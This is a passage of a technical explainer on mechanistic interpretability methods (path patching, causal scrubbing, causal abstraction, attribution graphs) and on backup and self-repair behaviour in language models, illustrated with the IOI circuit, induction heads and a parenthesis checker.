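The researchers applied this to induction in a two-layer model made only of attention heads. In the standard account, a previous-token head feeds an induction head's keys, while the induction head's queries and values come straight from the token embeddings. These paths explained only 28.2% of the two induction heads' effect on the loss. Adding paths through first-layer heads that attend to their own position raised the figure to 48.6%, and letting the heads match several preceding tokens instead of one raised it to 55.2%. The remaining errors suggested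 that one of the heads also copies words that tend to recur, regardless of what came before them. Adding the paths for this copying brought the total to 73.5%.

A high score also has limits, because units outside the chosen set of paths may still take part in the behaviour. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour that depends on a majority vote among identical units. Any set of paths that includes a majority of those units gets a perfect score.

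Their comparison of two kinds of replacement shows that whether a head counts as important depends heavily on the input $x_c$. On prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", GPT-2 small continues with a number 88.1% of the time. Adding random noise to the input of head 5.6 reduced this to 82.5%, and adding it to the input of head 6.1 reduced it to 83.9%. Using a different number as the replacement left the figures at 88.0% and 88.3%. Both heads probably help the model recognise that the text contains a number but carry little information about which number it is. Noise destroys both kinds of information, while swapping one number for another changes only the second. The experiment patched every path through each head, which amounts to ordinary activation patching, so the difference in results comes from the replacement and not from tracing separate paths.

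### What path patching can miss

Step 3 recomputes the blocks of neurons, so a head may seem to act directly even if its output affects the logits only after some neurons have transformed it. Step 3 also recomputes the normalisation, so a head that merely enlarged the final stream would seem to act directly too. To separate these effects, a researcher would have to hold the neurons and $\sigma$ at their clean values as well.

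The researcher also has to guess the receivers. In the IOI study, the name movers' copying behavior suggested testing their queries, but a less familiar head may provide no such clue. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and each later head has a query, a key and a value, so testing every connection would take 28,512 experiments, even without distinguishing token positions. There are far more whole paths, because at each of the twelve layers a path can go through one of twelve heads or skip the layer. That gives $13^{12}$, or about 23 trillion, paths, not counting those through neurons.

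An effect of zero along one route is also hard to interpret, because other components can still read the sender's output from the residual stream. Suppose two later heads read that output, and either can produce the answer alone. Patching the route to one head has no effect, because the other still reads the sender's original output. Researchers can check for this by patching several routes together and comparing the result with the sender's total effect.

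When there are several receivers, the algorithm leaves out their effects on one another. It computes each receiver's new value with all other heads held at their clean outputs, so the query of a name mover in layer 10 doesn't reflect changes in the name movers of layer 9. Wang and colleagues knew that name movers affect each other, since backup name movers take over when the main ones fail, so they patched the S-inhibition heads' entire output when they separated position from identity.

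### Isolating a single path

Patching one connection doesn't isolate one path. If a researcher changes what block 0 sends to block 1, the new output of block 1 reaches every later unit, and the measured effect combines all of those routes. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, avoid this by passing the change to only one unit at a time. Let $x_i$ be the normal input to the $i$-th unit on the path, $f_i$ the function that the unit computes, and $x_1'$ the first unit's input on the corrupted prompt. The changes along the path are

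$$\Delta_1 = f_1(x_1') - f_1(x_1), \qquad \Delta_{i+1} = f_{i+1}(x_{i+1}+\Delta_i) - f_{i+1}(x_{i+1}).$$

Only the last change enters the final stream. Units off the path never see any of them.

To avoid testing trillions of paths, the search starts at the output and adds one earlier unit at a time, extending a partial path only if its effect exceeds a threshold. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, it recovered 97.5% of the units in the published circuit but only 47.6% of the connections. Brunello and colleagues also submitted their method to the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a public comparison of methods for finding circuits. Its circuit performance ratio is higher for better circuits:

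| Method | GPT-2 small, IOI | Qwen-2.5, IOI | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Patching single connections | 2.30 | 1.21 | 0.85 |
| Isolated paths, removed | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Isolated paths, from a corrupted prompt | 2.24 | 0.35 | 0.45 |

Isolating paths worked about as well as patching single connections in GPT-2 small, but much worse in Qwen-2.5. The researchers suspect that their search found too few connections in the larger model. The benchmark also ranks connections, not paths, so they had to score each connection by adding up the scores of all the paths that use it, which discards much of what makes the method different.

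The search is particularly risky for weakly acting units because it assumes that no complete path has a larger effect than the partial path it extends. If two earlier units have opposing effects of 5 and −4.9 through the same partial path, that path has an effect of only about 0.1. The search may then drop the path and never reach either unit.

### Adding up all the paths

Another approach is to approximate the model with one in which the influence of all the paths can be calculated at once. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) do this with attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic. They train a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's blocks of neurons using features, which are directions that often correspond to a recognisable concept. Only a few features are active at a time. For a given prompt, they then freeze the attention patterns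 and the normalisation scale, so that each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. These contributions are the edges of the graph.

An edge between two features already combines every route between them through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. To include routes through other features, the researchers take the absolute value of each edge and scale the edges entering each node so that they add up to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, the total influence is

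$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I.$$

The entries of $A$ give the influence of single edges, those of $A^2$ the influence of paths with two edges, and so on.

In the toy network with output $0.1U + 3V$, let $U$ and $V$ both be 1. The edges into the output then have weights $0.1/3.1 \approx 0.03$ from $U$ and $3/3.1 \approx 0.97$ from $V$. All of $V$'s input comes from $U$, so the edge from $U$ to $V$ has weight 1. The direct influence of $U$ on the output is only 0.03, but its total influence is $0.03 + 0.97 \times 1 = 1$, the largest in the network.

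Ameisen and colleagues compared influence with the effects of ablating features on a sample of 20 prompts. Influence predicted the effect on the output better than direct edges did, and between pairs of features, its rank correlation with the effect of ablation was 0.72. But because the calculation uses absolute values, a unit whose routes cancel each other out can have a large influence and almost no total effect. The approximate model also diverges from the real one. Their responses to a disturbance were similar one layer later, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

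A more basic problem is that freezing the attention patterns hides units that act by redirecting attention, as it does in pattern-preserving ablation. For the IOI task, the graph would connect "Mary" strongly to the output without showing why the name movers attended to it. Freezing the normalisation scale likewise hides any neuron that acts by changing $\sigma$.

Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts on which this made their graphs "essentially useless". Given a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt", Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally" as the next word. The graph attributes this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt" that directed the model's attention there. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph connects the answer "B" to the letter B in the question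 without showing how the model picked out the right date. *DifFRACT* (2026), a more recent paper that traces circuits in an image generator, also treats attention as constant and leaves explaining it to future research.

### Explaining where a head attends

Anthropic researchers addressed the problem four months later. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use the fact that the match between a query and a key is a product of two sums. If the stream at the query's position is a sum of features $u_i$ with strengths $a_i$, and the stream at the key's position is a sum of features $v_j$ with strengths $b_j$, then, apart from constant and error terms,

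$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\; u_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j,$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term shows how much one pair of features raises or lowers the score. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph. To make this manageable, they describe the stream in terms of features at every layer, so that no edge passes through a chain of several heads.

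In the Aunt Sally example, the relevant heads responded to a feature on "Sally" that marks the name of an aunt or uncle. The researchers suppressed this feature only in the key calculations of a selected 3% to 10% of heads. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and suggested common names for aunts instead. This resembles path patching because the change reached only those heads' keys. When the researchers froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many, probably because other heads otherwise compensate.

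The method explains attention scores, but attention depends on how the scores at different positions compare. An S-inhibition head increases attention to "Mary" partly by lowering the score for "John", which the score for "Mary" alone would not reveal. Kamath and colleagues can see such negative contributions by inspecting the other positions, but have no automatic way of picking out the important ones. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) points to another difficulty, that dozens of attention components can affect a single edge, and proposes training models to use fewer connections. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits queries and keys into interpretable parts and measures how much of each score those parts leave unexplained.

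Another line of work traces attention in a single run, without a corrupted prompt. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, argue that patching can miss alternative routes and can cause other heads to compensate. They found that where a head attends often depends on only a few directions in its query and key matrices, so one can look for the earlier heads that write signals in those directions. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, improved the method by measuring each signal's effect on the final attention weight, which accounts for competition between positions. They remove the strongest signals from the calculation one by one until the head would no longer attend to the chosen position. The average IOI circuit shrank from 639 connections to 154 in GPT-2 small, and from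 7,086 to 215 in Gemma-2 2B.

Because this method works on one prompt at a time, it can also reveal differences that are lost in averaging. Franco and colleagues found that GPT-2 small uses clearly different IOI circuits depending on which name comes first, while Pythia-160M's circuits vary with the wording. The GPT-2 small circuit found with path patching was an average over many templates and both name orders, so a head's role in it may differ from sentence to sentence.

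Without a corrupted prompt, though, it is hard to tell a unit that contributes to the calculation from one that the behaviour depends on. Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, tested this on the IOI circuit. Their method works backwards through a single run, dividing credit for the output among earlier units and recording whether that credit passed through a query, a key or a value. Over 100 prompts, it recovered the connections that path patching had found. S-inhibition heads appeared among the inputs to the name movers' queries every time, typically ranked first, but among the inputs to their keys only 48% of the time, typically ranked tenth.

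However, units in the first layer received high credit on every prompt, whether or not it involved the task. Chen and colleagues could identify this only by running matched ABC sentences. On those sentences, the published circuit's units in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the relevant inputs 30 to 70 percentage points less often, while the frequency for first-layer units hardly changed. In layers 7 and 8, where the S-inhibition heads are, the drop was only about 15 points, within the range for units outside the circuit. The intervention on the name movers' queries remains the better evidence for those heads.

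## Causal scrubbing: testing a whole explanation

The published account of the IOI circuit specifies which heads matter, what information each one carries and which later heads receive it. The researchers tested most of these claims separately. Even if every claim passes its own test, the account may be incomplete, because units that it omits may have been working normally in each experiment.

Causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research published in 2022, tests all the claims in an explanation together. The researcher writes down the explanation precisely, works out which activations it implies are interchangeable, and swaps all of them at random in the same run. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an early draft of this work, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues point out that ablation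 is suited to testing which parts matter but not what information they process. Path patching, a simpler related method, tests which routes matter, and causal scrubbing can also test what information they carry.

### The three parts of a hypothesis

The researcher first chooses a dataset and a measure of behaviour, usually the model's loss. A hypothesis about that behaviour then has three parts, $h = (G, I, m)$:

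- $G$ is a graph of the model's computation. Its nodes are calculations, and its arrows show which results feed into which. The researcher can redraw it at any level of detail, provided that it still gives the same output as the model on every input in the dataset.
- $I$ is the interpretation, a graph whose nodes compute things a person can understand, such as whether a number exceeds 3.
- $m$ maps each node of $I$ to a different node of $G$. Wherever $I$ has an arrow, $G$ must have one between the corresponding nodes.

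Under the hypothesis, any node of $G$ with no counterpart in $I$ is unimportant. The map implies only that if two inputs give a node of $I$ the same value, the corresponding activations in the model are interchangeable. It doesn't specify how an activation encodes a value.

In Redwood's example, each input is three numbers, $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, with a true-or-false label. The nodes A, B and C feed into D, which determines the model's answer. The hypothesis is that A checks whether $z_1 > 3$, B checks whether $z_2 > 3$, and D checks whether at least one of these is true. Under this hypothesis, C is unimportant, and so are the numbers that A and B ignore.

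### Resampling step by step

The algorithm starts at the output and works back towards the input. Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 9.

1. Draw a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7) with the label "true". The model's answer will be scored against this label.
2. The interpretation gives D the value "true" for this input. Draw another input for which it does the same, such as (2, 9, 1).
3. For (2, 9, 1), A should be false and B true. Draw one input that makes A false, such as (1, 7, 8), and separately draw one that makes B true, such as (0, 5, 3). Since C is unimportant, take its activation from any input, such as (4, 1, 6).
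4. A should depend only on its first number. Keep the 1 from (1, 7, 8) and take the other two numbers from a random input, such as (9, 9, 2), so that A receives (1, 9, 2). Do the same for B, keeping only its second number. If the random input is (8, 2, 0), B receives (8, 5, 0).
5. Compute D from these activations of A, B and C, and score the answer against the label from step 1.

The researcher repeats this many times and averages the loss. In this run, the model receives only pieces of five other inputs, not the reference input. If the hypothesis is right, D is still true.

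Now suppose A really checks whether $z_1 > 5$. The hypothesis treats every first number from 4 to 9 as equivalent, so the algorithm may replace an 8 with a 4. If all numbers are equally common, A will be off in a third of the runs in which it should be on according to the interpretation. Whenever B is off too, the model's answer may change.

### Writing down a claim about a weak unit

A researcher claims that a unit is unimportant by leaving it out of the interpretation. The algorithm then gives random activations to that unit and everything else the interpretation omits. This is a harder test than ablating units one at a time, because hundreds of small contributions disappear together. It can still miss the importance of an omitted backup unit, because the units the backup would replace are working normally.

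A more specific claim might be that the S-inhibition heads pass the repeated name's position (first or second) to the name movers' queries, and do nothing else. The interpretation then has a node for this position, with a single arrow to the queries. When computing the queries, the algorithm takes the heads' outputs from another sentence in which the repeated name has the same position, whatever the names are. For every other component that uses these outputs, it takes them from a random sentence.

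This claim would probably lose part of the behaviour, because the heads also carry some information about which name is repeated.

For an entropy neuron, the claim is that it acts only by changing the normalisation scale. The researcher can redraw the last step of the model so that the neuron's activation appears twice. Leaving out the constants and the mean subtraction,

$$\text{logits} = \frac{r_0 + a_1 c}{\sigma(r_0 + a_2 c)}\,W_U,$$

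where $c$ is the neuron's write column and $r_0$ is the rest of the final stream. In a normal run, $a_1$ and $a_2$ are equal. If the claim is right, giving $a_1$ a random value while leaving $a_2$ alone should preserve the loss. This is almost the same as the direct-effect measurement that researchers made on entropy neurons, except that they used the average activation instead of a random one.

### What a preserved or lost behaviour implies

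The usual score is the share of loss recovered,

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{model}}},$$

where the baseline is a run in which the relevant information has been destroyed, for example by shuffling the labels.

If scrubbing makes the model clearly worse, some part of the hypothesis is wrong, because a correct hypothesis allows only harmless swaps. The score doesn't show which part is wrong, but the researcher can find out by scrubbing the parts separately.

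A preserved behaviour is weaker evidence because false hypotheses can make true predictions, as Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, explained in the discussion of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023). The method tests the hypothesis's prediction that a certain set of swaps won't change the average result. In the extreme case, an interpretation in which every node keeps all the information it receives allows no meaningful swaps, so it scores 100% without explaining anything. A high score is therefore impressive only if the hypothesis allowed many swaps.

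### The parenthesis checker

Redwood first applied the method to a three-layer transformer that decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. A balanced string has as many opening as closing parentheses, and no closing parenthesis comes before its partner. The researchers already had an explanation of the model, which they divided into three claims:

1. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 report whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind. Head 2.1 reports whether the nesting depth ever becomes negative.
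2. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information from the first parenthesis's position, where head 0.0 has stored the overall proportion of opening parentheses.
3. Head 2.1 combines separate checks of the nesting depth at every position.

| Claims tested | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93% |
| 1 and 2 | 88% |
| 1 and 3 | 84% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 72% |

The score fell as the claims became more specific, because more specific claims allowed more swaps. The test of the full hypothesis combined up to 51 inputs in a single run, 42 of them feeding head 2.1. This is a severe test of claim 3, since a false positive at any position can make the head's output indicate that the string is unbalanced.

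In an earlier version of claim 1, heads 1.0 and 2.0 checked only for equal numbers and ignored the first parenthesis. That version recovered 88%. The researchers noted that they would not have known from this score alone that anything was missing. They discovered the check on the first parenthesis by looking at how the heads responded to particular strings.

The full hypothesis recovered 72% of the loss, less than a program that ignored the string could recover. The model's normal loss was 0.0003, shuffling the labels raised it to 4.30, and under the full hypothesis it was 1.22. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, so a program that always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of 0.57, which is 87% recovered on the same scale. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the explanation, because the scrubbed model still makes very confident predictions and the loss heavily penalises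 confident mistakes. The scrubbed model's accuracy was 82%, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

### Induction heads

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes the other application, to a two-layer model with eight attention heads per layer and no blocks of neurons. The researchers tested it on text where induction was likely to help. The model's loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when they replaced the outputs of its two induction heads with outputs from other text. They scored each hypothesis by how much of this 0.053 gap it recovered.

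They began with the standard account of where an induction head's queries, keys and values come from. They then refined it, scrubbing the three separately and together:

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Add first-layer heads' typical attention to nearby tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
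| Also leave several first-layer heads unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Replace that step with a specific claim about three heads | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The separate scores showed that the account of the values was nearly right from the start, while the account of the queries missed half of what mattered. Part of what it missed came from three first-layer heads that often attend to earlier copies of the current token. Leaving these heads unscrubbed raised the score to 91% but did not explain their role.

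The final hypothesis is that those heads produce the same output by attending to copies of the current token as they would by attending only to the current token, because every copy has the same embedding in the first layer. The researchers wrote each head's output as this predicted output plus an error, and took the error from other text. This made the explanation more specific, and the score fell only from 91% to 86%.

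These experiments used only part of the method. The researchers paired each text with only one other text, and their interpretation was a copy of the model's graph with the supposedly unimportant arrows removed. The scores therefore show which routes the induction heads depend on, as path patching would, but not which features of the text those routes carry.

### How a false hypothesis can pass

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tests the method on small artificial programs whose workings are known. One program adds four digits in a particular order, and each of the 24 hypotheses is a possible order. The loss was 0 for the correct order and generally rose as the hypothesized order got further from it. Shuffling the labels gave a loss of 68.2.

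But other false hypotheses passed because their errors cancelled. In one example, a program is supposed to add a list of numbers, the last of which is either 1 or −1, but its answer is always 2 too high. The false hypothesis is that the last number is irrelevant. Swapping that number leaves the error at 2 half the time, reduces it to 0 a quarter of the time and raises it to 4 a quarter of the time. The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss.

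The simplest remedy is to compare the losses on each example before averaging:

$$E\,\bigl|L_{\text{scrubbed}} - L_{\text{model}}\bigr| \quad\text{instead of}\quad \bigl|E[L_{\text{scrubbed}}] - E[L_{\text{model}}]\bigr|.$$

In the example, the first quantity is 1 and the second is 0. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* recommends looking at individual examples, and Redwood's researchers told its authors they had started doing this.

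The developers preferred averages because they wanted to explain why a model performs well overall, without also having to explain random noise in its predictions. A commenter objected that a mechanism with no net effect on one dataset may be crucial on another. Comparing results example by example is safer for weakly acting units, because a hypothesis that omitted one, such as an entropy neuron, could easily pass a test based on average loss.

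Omitting a unit that opposes the behaviour can also make a hypothesis look more accurate than it is. Two heads in the IOI circuit lower the model's score for the correct name. If a hypothesis leaves them out as unimportant, causal scrubbing replaces their outputs with random ones, which may improve performance enough to hide that the hypothesis also omits a helpful unit.

Swaps can help the model for the wrong reason even when they remove no opposing unit. If two noisy contributions tend to err in the same direction, drawing them from separate inputs makes their sum less noisy. For example, if each has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.5, the variance of the sum falls from 3 to 2. In the parenthesis checker, drawing some of head 2.1's inputs more independently raised one hypothesis's score from 77% to 81%, which the researchers considered unjustified.

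A hypothesis can also pass because it is too coarse. The hypothesis that part of a model sorts a list doesn't specify a sorting method, so scrubbing can't show which one the model uses. A hypothesis that specified the steps of one method would fail if the model used another. Scrubbing also can't distinguish features that match the same inputs in the dataset. If the dataset in Redwood's example contained no 4s or 5s, this would be true of "greater than 3" and "greater than 5". *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, warns that the method relies heavily on the hypothesis and can misidentify correlated features.

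Redwood suggests using an adversary to catch such errors. The adversary makes the hypothesis more specific in whichever way changes the score most, which exposes mechanisms that the original hypothesis left out. Shlegeris describes a similar test that uses the most damaging set of swaps the hypothesis allows, instead of the fullest set. A co-author of *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* thought that looking at the worst case would catch the paper's main examples but might give less information about how wrong a hypothesis is.

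### Limits of the dataset and the cost

The algorithm can swap activations only between inputs in the dataset. Redwood gives the example of a hypothesis about text with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular last name at 13, 46 and 234. Probably only one text on the web fits. The algorithm would then have to replace that text's activation with itself, and the hypothesis would pass without being tested.

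Continuous features cause a similar problem because the algorithm requires exact agreement. If a unit represents a probability, the algorithm can't swap its activation for 0.70 with its activation for 0.71, even though the model might treat them alike. Redwood experimented with a version that makes some swaps more likely than others, but conceptual problems remained, such as how to combine two hypotheses.

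The computation can also be slow, since the algorithm visits a node once for every path from it to the output. If every node in the interpretation has two important inputs, tracing back 20 steps requires about a million visits at the 20th step alone. Redwood acknowledged that the amount of computation can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

### Causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing tests only swaps that should make no difference. A more general theory also covers changes that *should* alter the output. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, use it to describe patching, path patching, ablation and causal scrubbing in common terms. They treat both the network $L$ and the explanation $H$ as causal models, in which one can set any variable and calculate the consequences. For an explanation to be exact, every intervention $i$ on the network must satisfy

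$$\tau\bigl(\mathrm{Solve}(L_i)\bigr) = \mathrm{Solve}\bigl(H_{\omega(i)}\bigr).$$

Here $\mathrm{Solve}$ gives the values of all the variables after an intervention, $\omega$ translates an intervention on the network into one on the explanation, and $\tau$ translates the network's state into the explanation's terms. Intervening on the network and then translating the resulting state must give the same result as translating the intervention and applying it to the explanation.

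In practice, researchers test this with interchange interventions, which set a variable to the value it has on another input. In Redwood's example again, on the input (5, 1, 7), A is true and B is false, so D is true. According to the explanation, replacing A with its value on (2, 8, 4), which is false, should make D false, so the network's answer should change too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network's answer matches the explanation's prediction.

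Causal scrubbing would never make this swap, because the two inputs disagree about A. Interchange interventions can therefore provide stronger evidence about what a unit carries. When researchers reversed the position signal in the IOI task, the model switched to the wrong name, as their explanation predicted. That result is more informative than showing that swaps between sentences with the same signal don't hurt performance. Interchange interventions also compare results input by input, so errors on different inputs can't cancel.

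Causal scrubbing is also stricter because it treats every path separately. It can give two downstream components different versions of the same unit's output, and so test a claim that the unit matters to only one of them. A basic interchange intervention changes the unit's output for every component that reads it. Geiger and colleagues also define a recursive version, in which the inserted value may itself be the result of an earlier interchange, and they use it to describe path patching. Another version handles variables spread over many neurons by first converting the activations to a new set of coordinates.

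*Position* (2026), a paper on the unstated assumptions behind causal claims in interpretability, points out that causal abstraction assumes the network still corresponds to the explanation after an intervention. A swap can combine activations that never occur together, and the correspondence may fail for those combinations even if it holds on ordinary inputs. A test could then fail more because the combination is unusual than because the explanation is wrong about how the model normally works.

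### How high to set the standard

Variengien, a co-author of the IOI study, later applied causal scrubbing to its published circuit. The test left the blocks of neurons free on every path in the circuit and replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's output on a sentence with different names. Shlegeris has described Redwood's results on this task as mediocre.

In comments on Redwood Research's original publication, Shlegeris also admitted he had been wrong to think the meaning of "loss explained" was clear. A score of 95% would suggest that an explanation is basically correct, but a lower score could mean that it misses minor details or that it is useless. Shlegeris proposed judging explanations by whether they help with a practical task, such as finding inputs that make the model fail. The disappointing scores contributed to Redwood's decision to stop working on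 interpretability a few months later.

Some readers worried that causal scrubbing set too high a standard for calling something a circuit. Shlegeris replied that if a hypothesis is true, the swaps it allows should be harmless, so a failed test is hard to reconcile with it. This holds for hypotheses that claim to be complete. A researcher who claims only that the S-inhibition heads redirect attention doesn't need to explain the whole IOI behaviour, and can test the claim by scrubbing only those heads and leaving the rest of the model intact.

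The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as two popular ways to validate a circuit, and estimates that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour. But researchers don't always hold their circuits to the standard of causal scrubbing. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studies models trained with most of their weights set to zero, which makes their circuits unusually simple. Even these circuits were not fully faithful by that standard. In early tests, one of causal scrubbing's two requirements was much harder to satisfy on its own than mean ablation, so the researchers used mean ablation instead.

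They defend this choice by arguing that unusual activations should harm a model much more often than help it, so mean ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. This is a reasonable defence of their claims about which units matter, but mean ablation outside a circuit doesn't test what the units inside it represent. They also accept that replacing activations with a constant can remove variation the model relies on. To reduce this risk, they checked that ablating the parts they considered important destroyed the model's performance.

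## Units that act when others fail

The tests described so far mostly look for a change in behaviour when a researcher changes a unit or a route. A backup is a unit that does little until another unit fails, so these tests may show no change. There is a simple argument that such a unit doesn't matter:

1. A unit matters to a behaviour only if changing that unit changes the behaviour.
2. Changing a backup alone changes nothing.
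3. Therefore, the backup doesn't matter.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them.

### Causes that make no difference

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the idea behind the first premise to the philosophers David Hume and David Lewis. On the counterfactual theory of causation, an effect depends on a cause if it would happen with the cause but not without it. Mueller argues that interpretability researchers take this theory for granted. Lewis held that such dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary.

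One reason is overdetermination, in which several causes act at once and each would be enough alone. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) notes that the term normally refers to causes that contribute to an effect without being necessary for it. If two heads each write "Mary" strongly enough to produce the right answer, removing either one changes nothing, so by the first premise neither head matters. But removing both destroys the behaviour, so the first premise is false as a general rule. Mueller concludes that interventions on single units will systematically miss such causes.

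In pre-emption, only one of the possible causes produces the effect. *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (2011), which presents a small programming language for causal diagrams, gives the example of a private who acts on a general's order but would have acted on a major's if the general had stayed silent. The private would still act if the general were silenced, so the premise wrongly implies that the general's order was not a cause. The premise is less clearly wrong about the major, whose order had no influence here.

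A completely idle backup unit plays no part in producing the intact model's output, so the argument that it doesn't matter to that output reaches the right conclusion, though from a false premise. But the backup may be decisive after a researcher removes some other unit, which is the relevant case for anyone who hopes to delete a behaviour by removing the units that normally produce it. A claim that a unit matters should therefore specify which other units are working.

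### The discovery of backup name movers

Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers while checking whether they had missed any ordinary name movers. Knocking out all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, so they repeated path patching with those three heads still knocked out and picked the eight heads that now had the largest direct effects.

In the intact model, four of these eight heads closely resemble name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, one mostly copies the first "John", and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses, which here means the second "John". Ranking heads by their effect after a knockout therefore groups together backup heads that normally do different things.

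The discovery also exposed a weakness in the usual test of a circuit, which is whether it can perform the task when everything else is ablated. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits, either of which is enough. An explanation that mentions only one of them would pass. They therefore added a requirement that the circuit and the whole model respond alike to further damage. If $F$ is the average logit difference, $M$ the model, $C$ the circuit and $K$ any set of units in the circuit, then

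$$\text{incompleteness} = \bigl|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\bigr|$$

should be small for every $K$.

A smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the two heads that oppose the correct name, came within 0.1 of the intact model's logit difference, while the full circuit came only within 0.46. But when the researchers knocked out whole classes of heads in both the model and the smaller circuit, the model kept working much better. The full circuit stayed close to the model on this test. However, when the researchers searched for the sets of heads whose removal would make the full circuit and the model differ most, they found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The full circuit therefore doesn't explain how the model responds to some knockouts.

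To justify including a head $v$ in the circuit, the researchers looked for some set $K$ whose removal made that head matter:

$$\bigl|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)\bigr|.$$

"Interpretability in the Wild" tested each head in its circuit by removing it after a set of other heads had already been removed. For every head, it reports a set for which this changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. The test counts a unit as mattering if changing it changes the behaviour when some other units are missing, which is a weaker requirement than the false premise that a unit must have an effect when changed alone. However, a circuit of 26 heads offers over 33 million possible sets for each head, and an unimportant head might pass with one of them by luck. The result is stronger evidence if the researcher chooses the set in advance.

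### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found a similar case in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, in which later layers compensated for disruption to an earlier one. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. To see which layers responded, they resampled one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts and compared the direct effects of all later layers before and after.

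Later layers compensated for an ablation in two ways. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to promote the answer more strongly, while the other attention layers barely changed. Late blocks of neurons, which normally lower the logit of the model's top answer, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

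The compensation was roughly proportional to what the removed layer had contributed. The relationship was closest for layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance. Almost all of the response to removing that layer came from the late blocks of neurons, so the compensation there was mainly reduced opposition.

Wang and colleagues guessed that models learn backups because dropout forces them to cope with missing parts during training. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because Chinchilla has backups and was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may sometimes break parts of a network by accident, which would also favor robustness.

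Mueller discusses an example from the philosopher Ned Hall that has the same structure as self-repair. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder. Similarly, an ablation may change a later head's response, and the model's answer may depend on that response, even though the ablation hardly changes the answer. To detect this pattern, a researcher has to measure the later head as well as the answer.

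### Self-repair on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested whether self-repair also occurs when only one head is missing and the text is not a specially chosen task. They defined it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit after an ablation and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head normally adds 0.5 to the logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$.

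Researchers replaced the output of each attention head in Pythia-1B with its output on different text, using a million tokens of the model's training data, and ran similar tests on other models. For many heads in later layers, the rest of the model made up for part of the loss on average, an effect called self-repair. The amount varied widely between tokens. Sometimes there was almost no compensation, and sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

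Some heads in the last layer also showed self-repair, although no later unit could have responded. In Pythia models, the attention heads and neurons of a layer read the same input, so a last-layer head can't affect the neurons beside it. The only remaining explanation is normalisation. If the final scale is $S$ before the ablation and $S'$ after it, then

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}.$$

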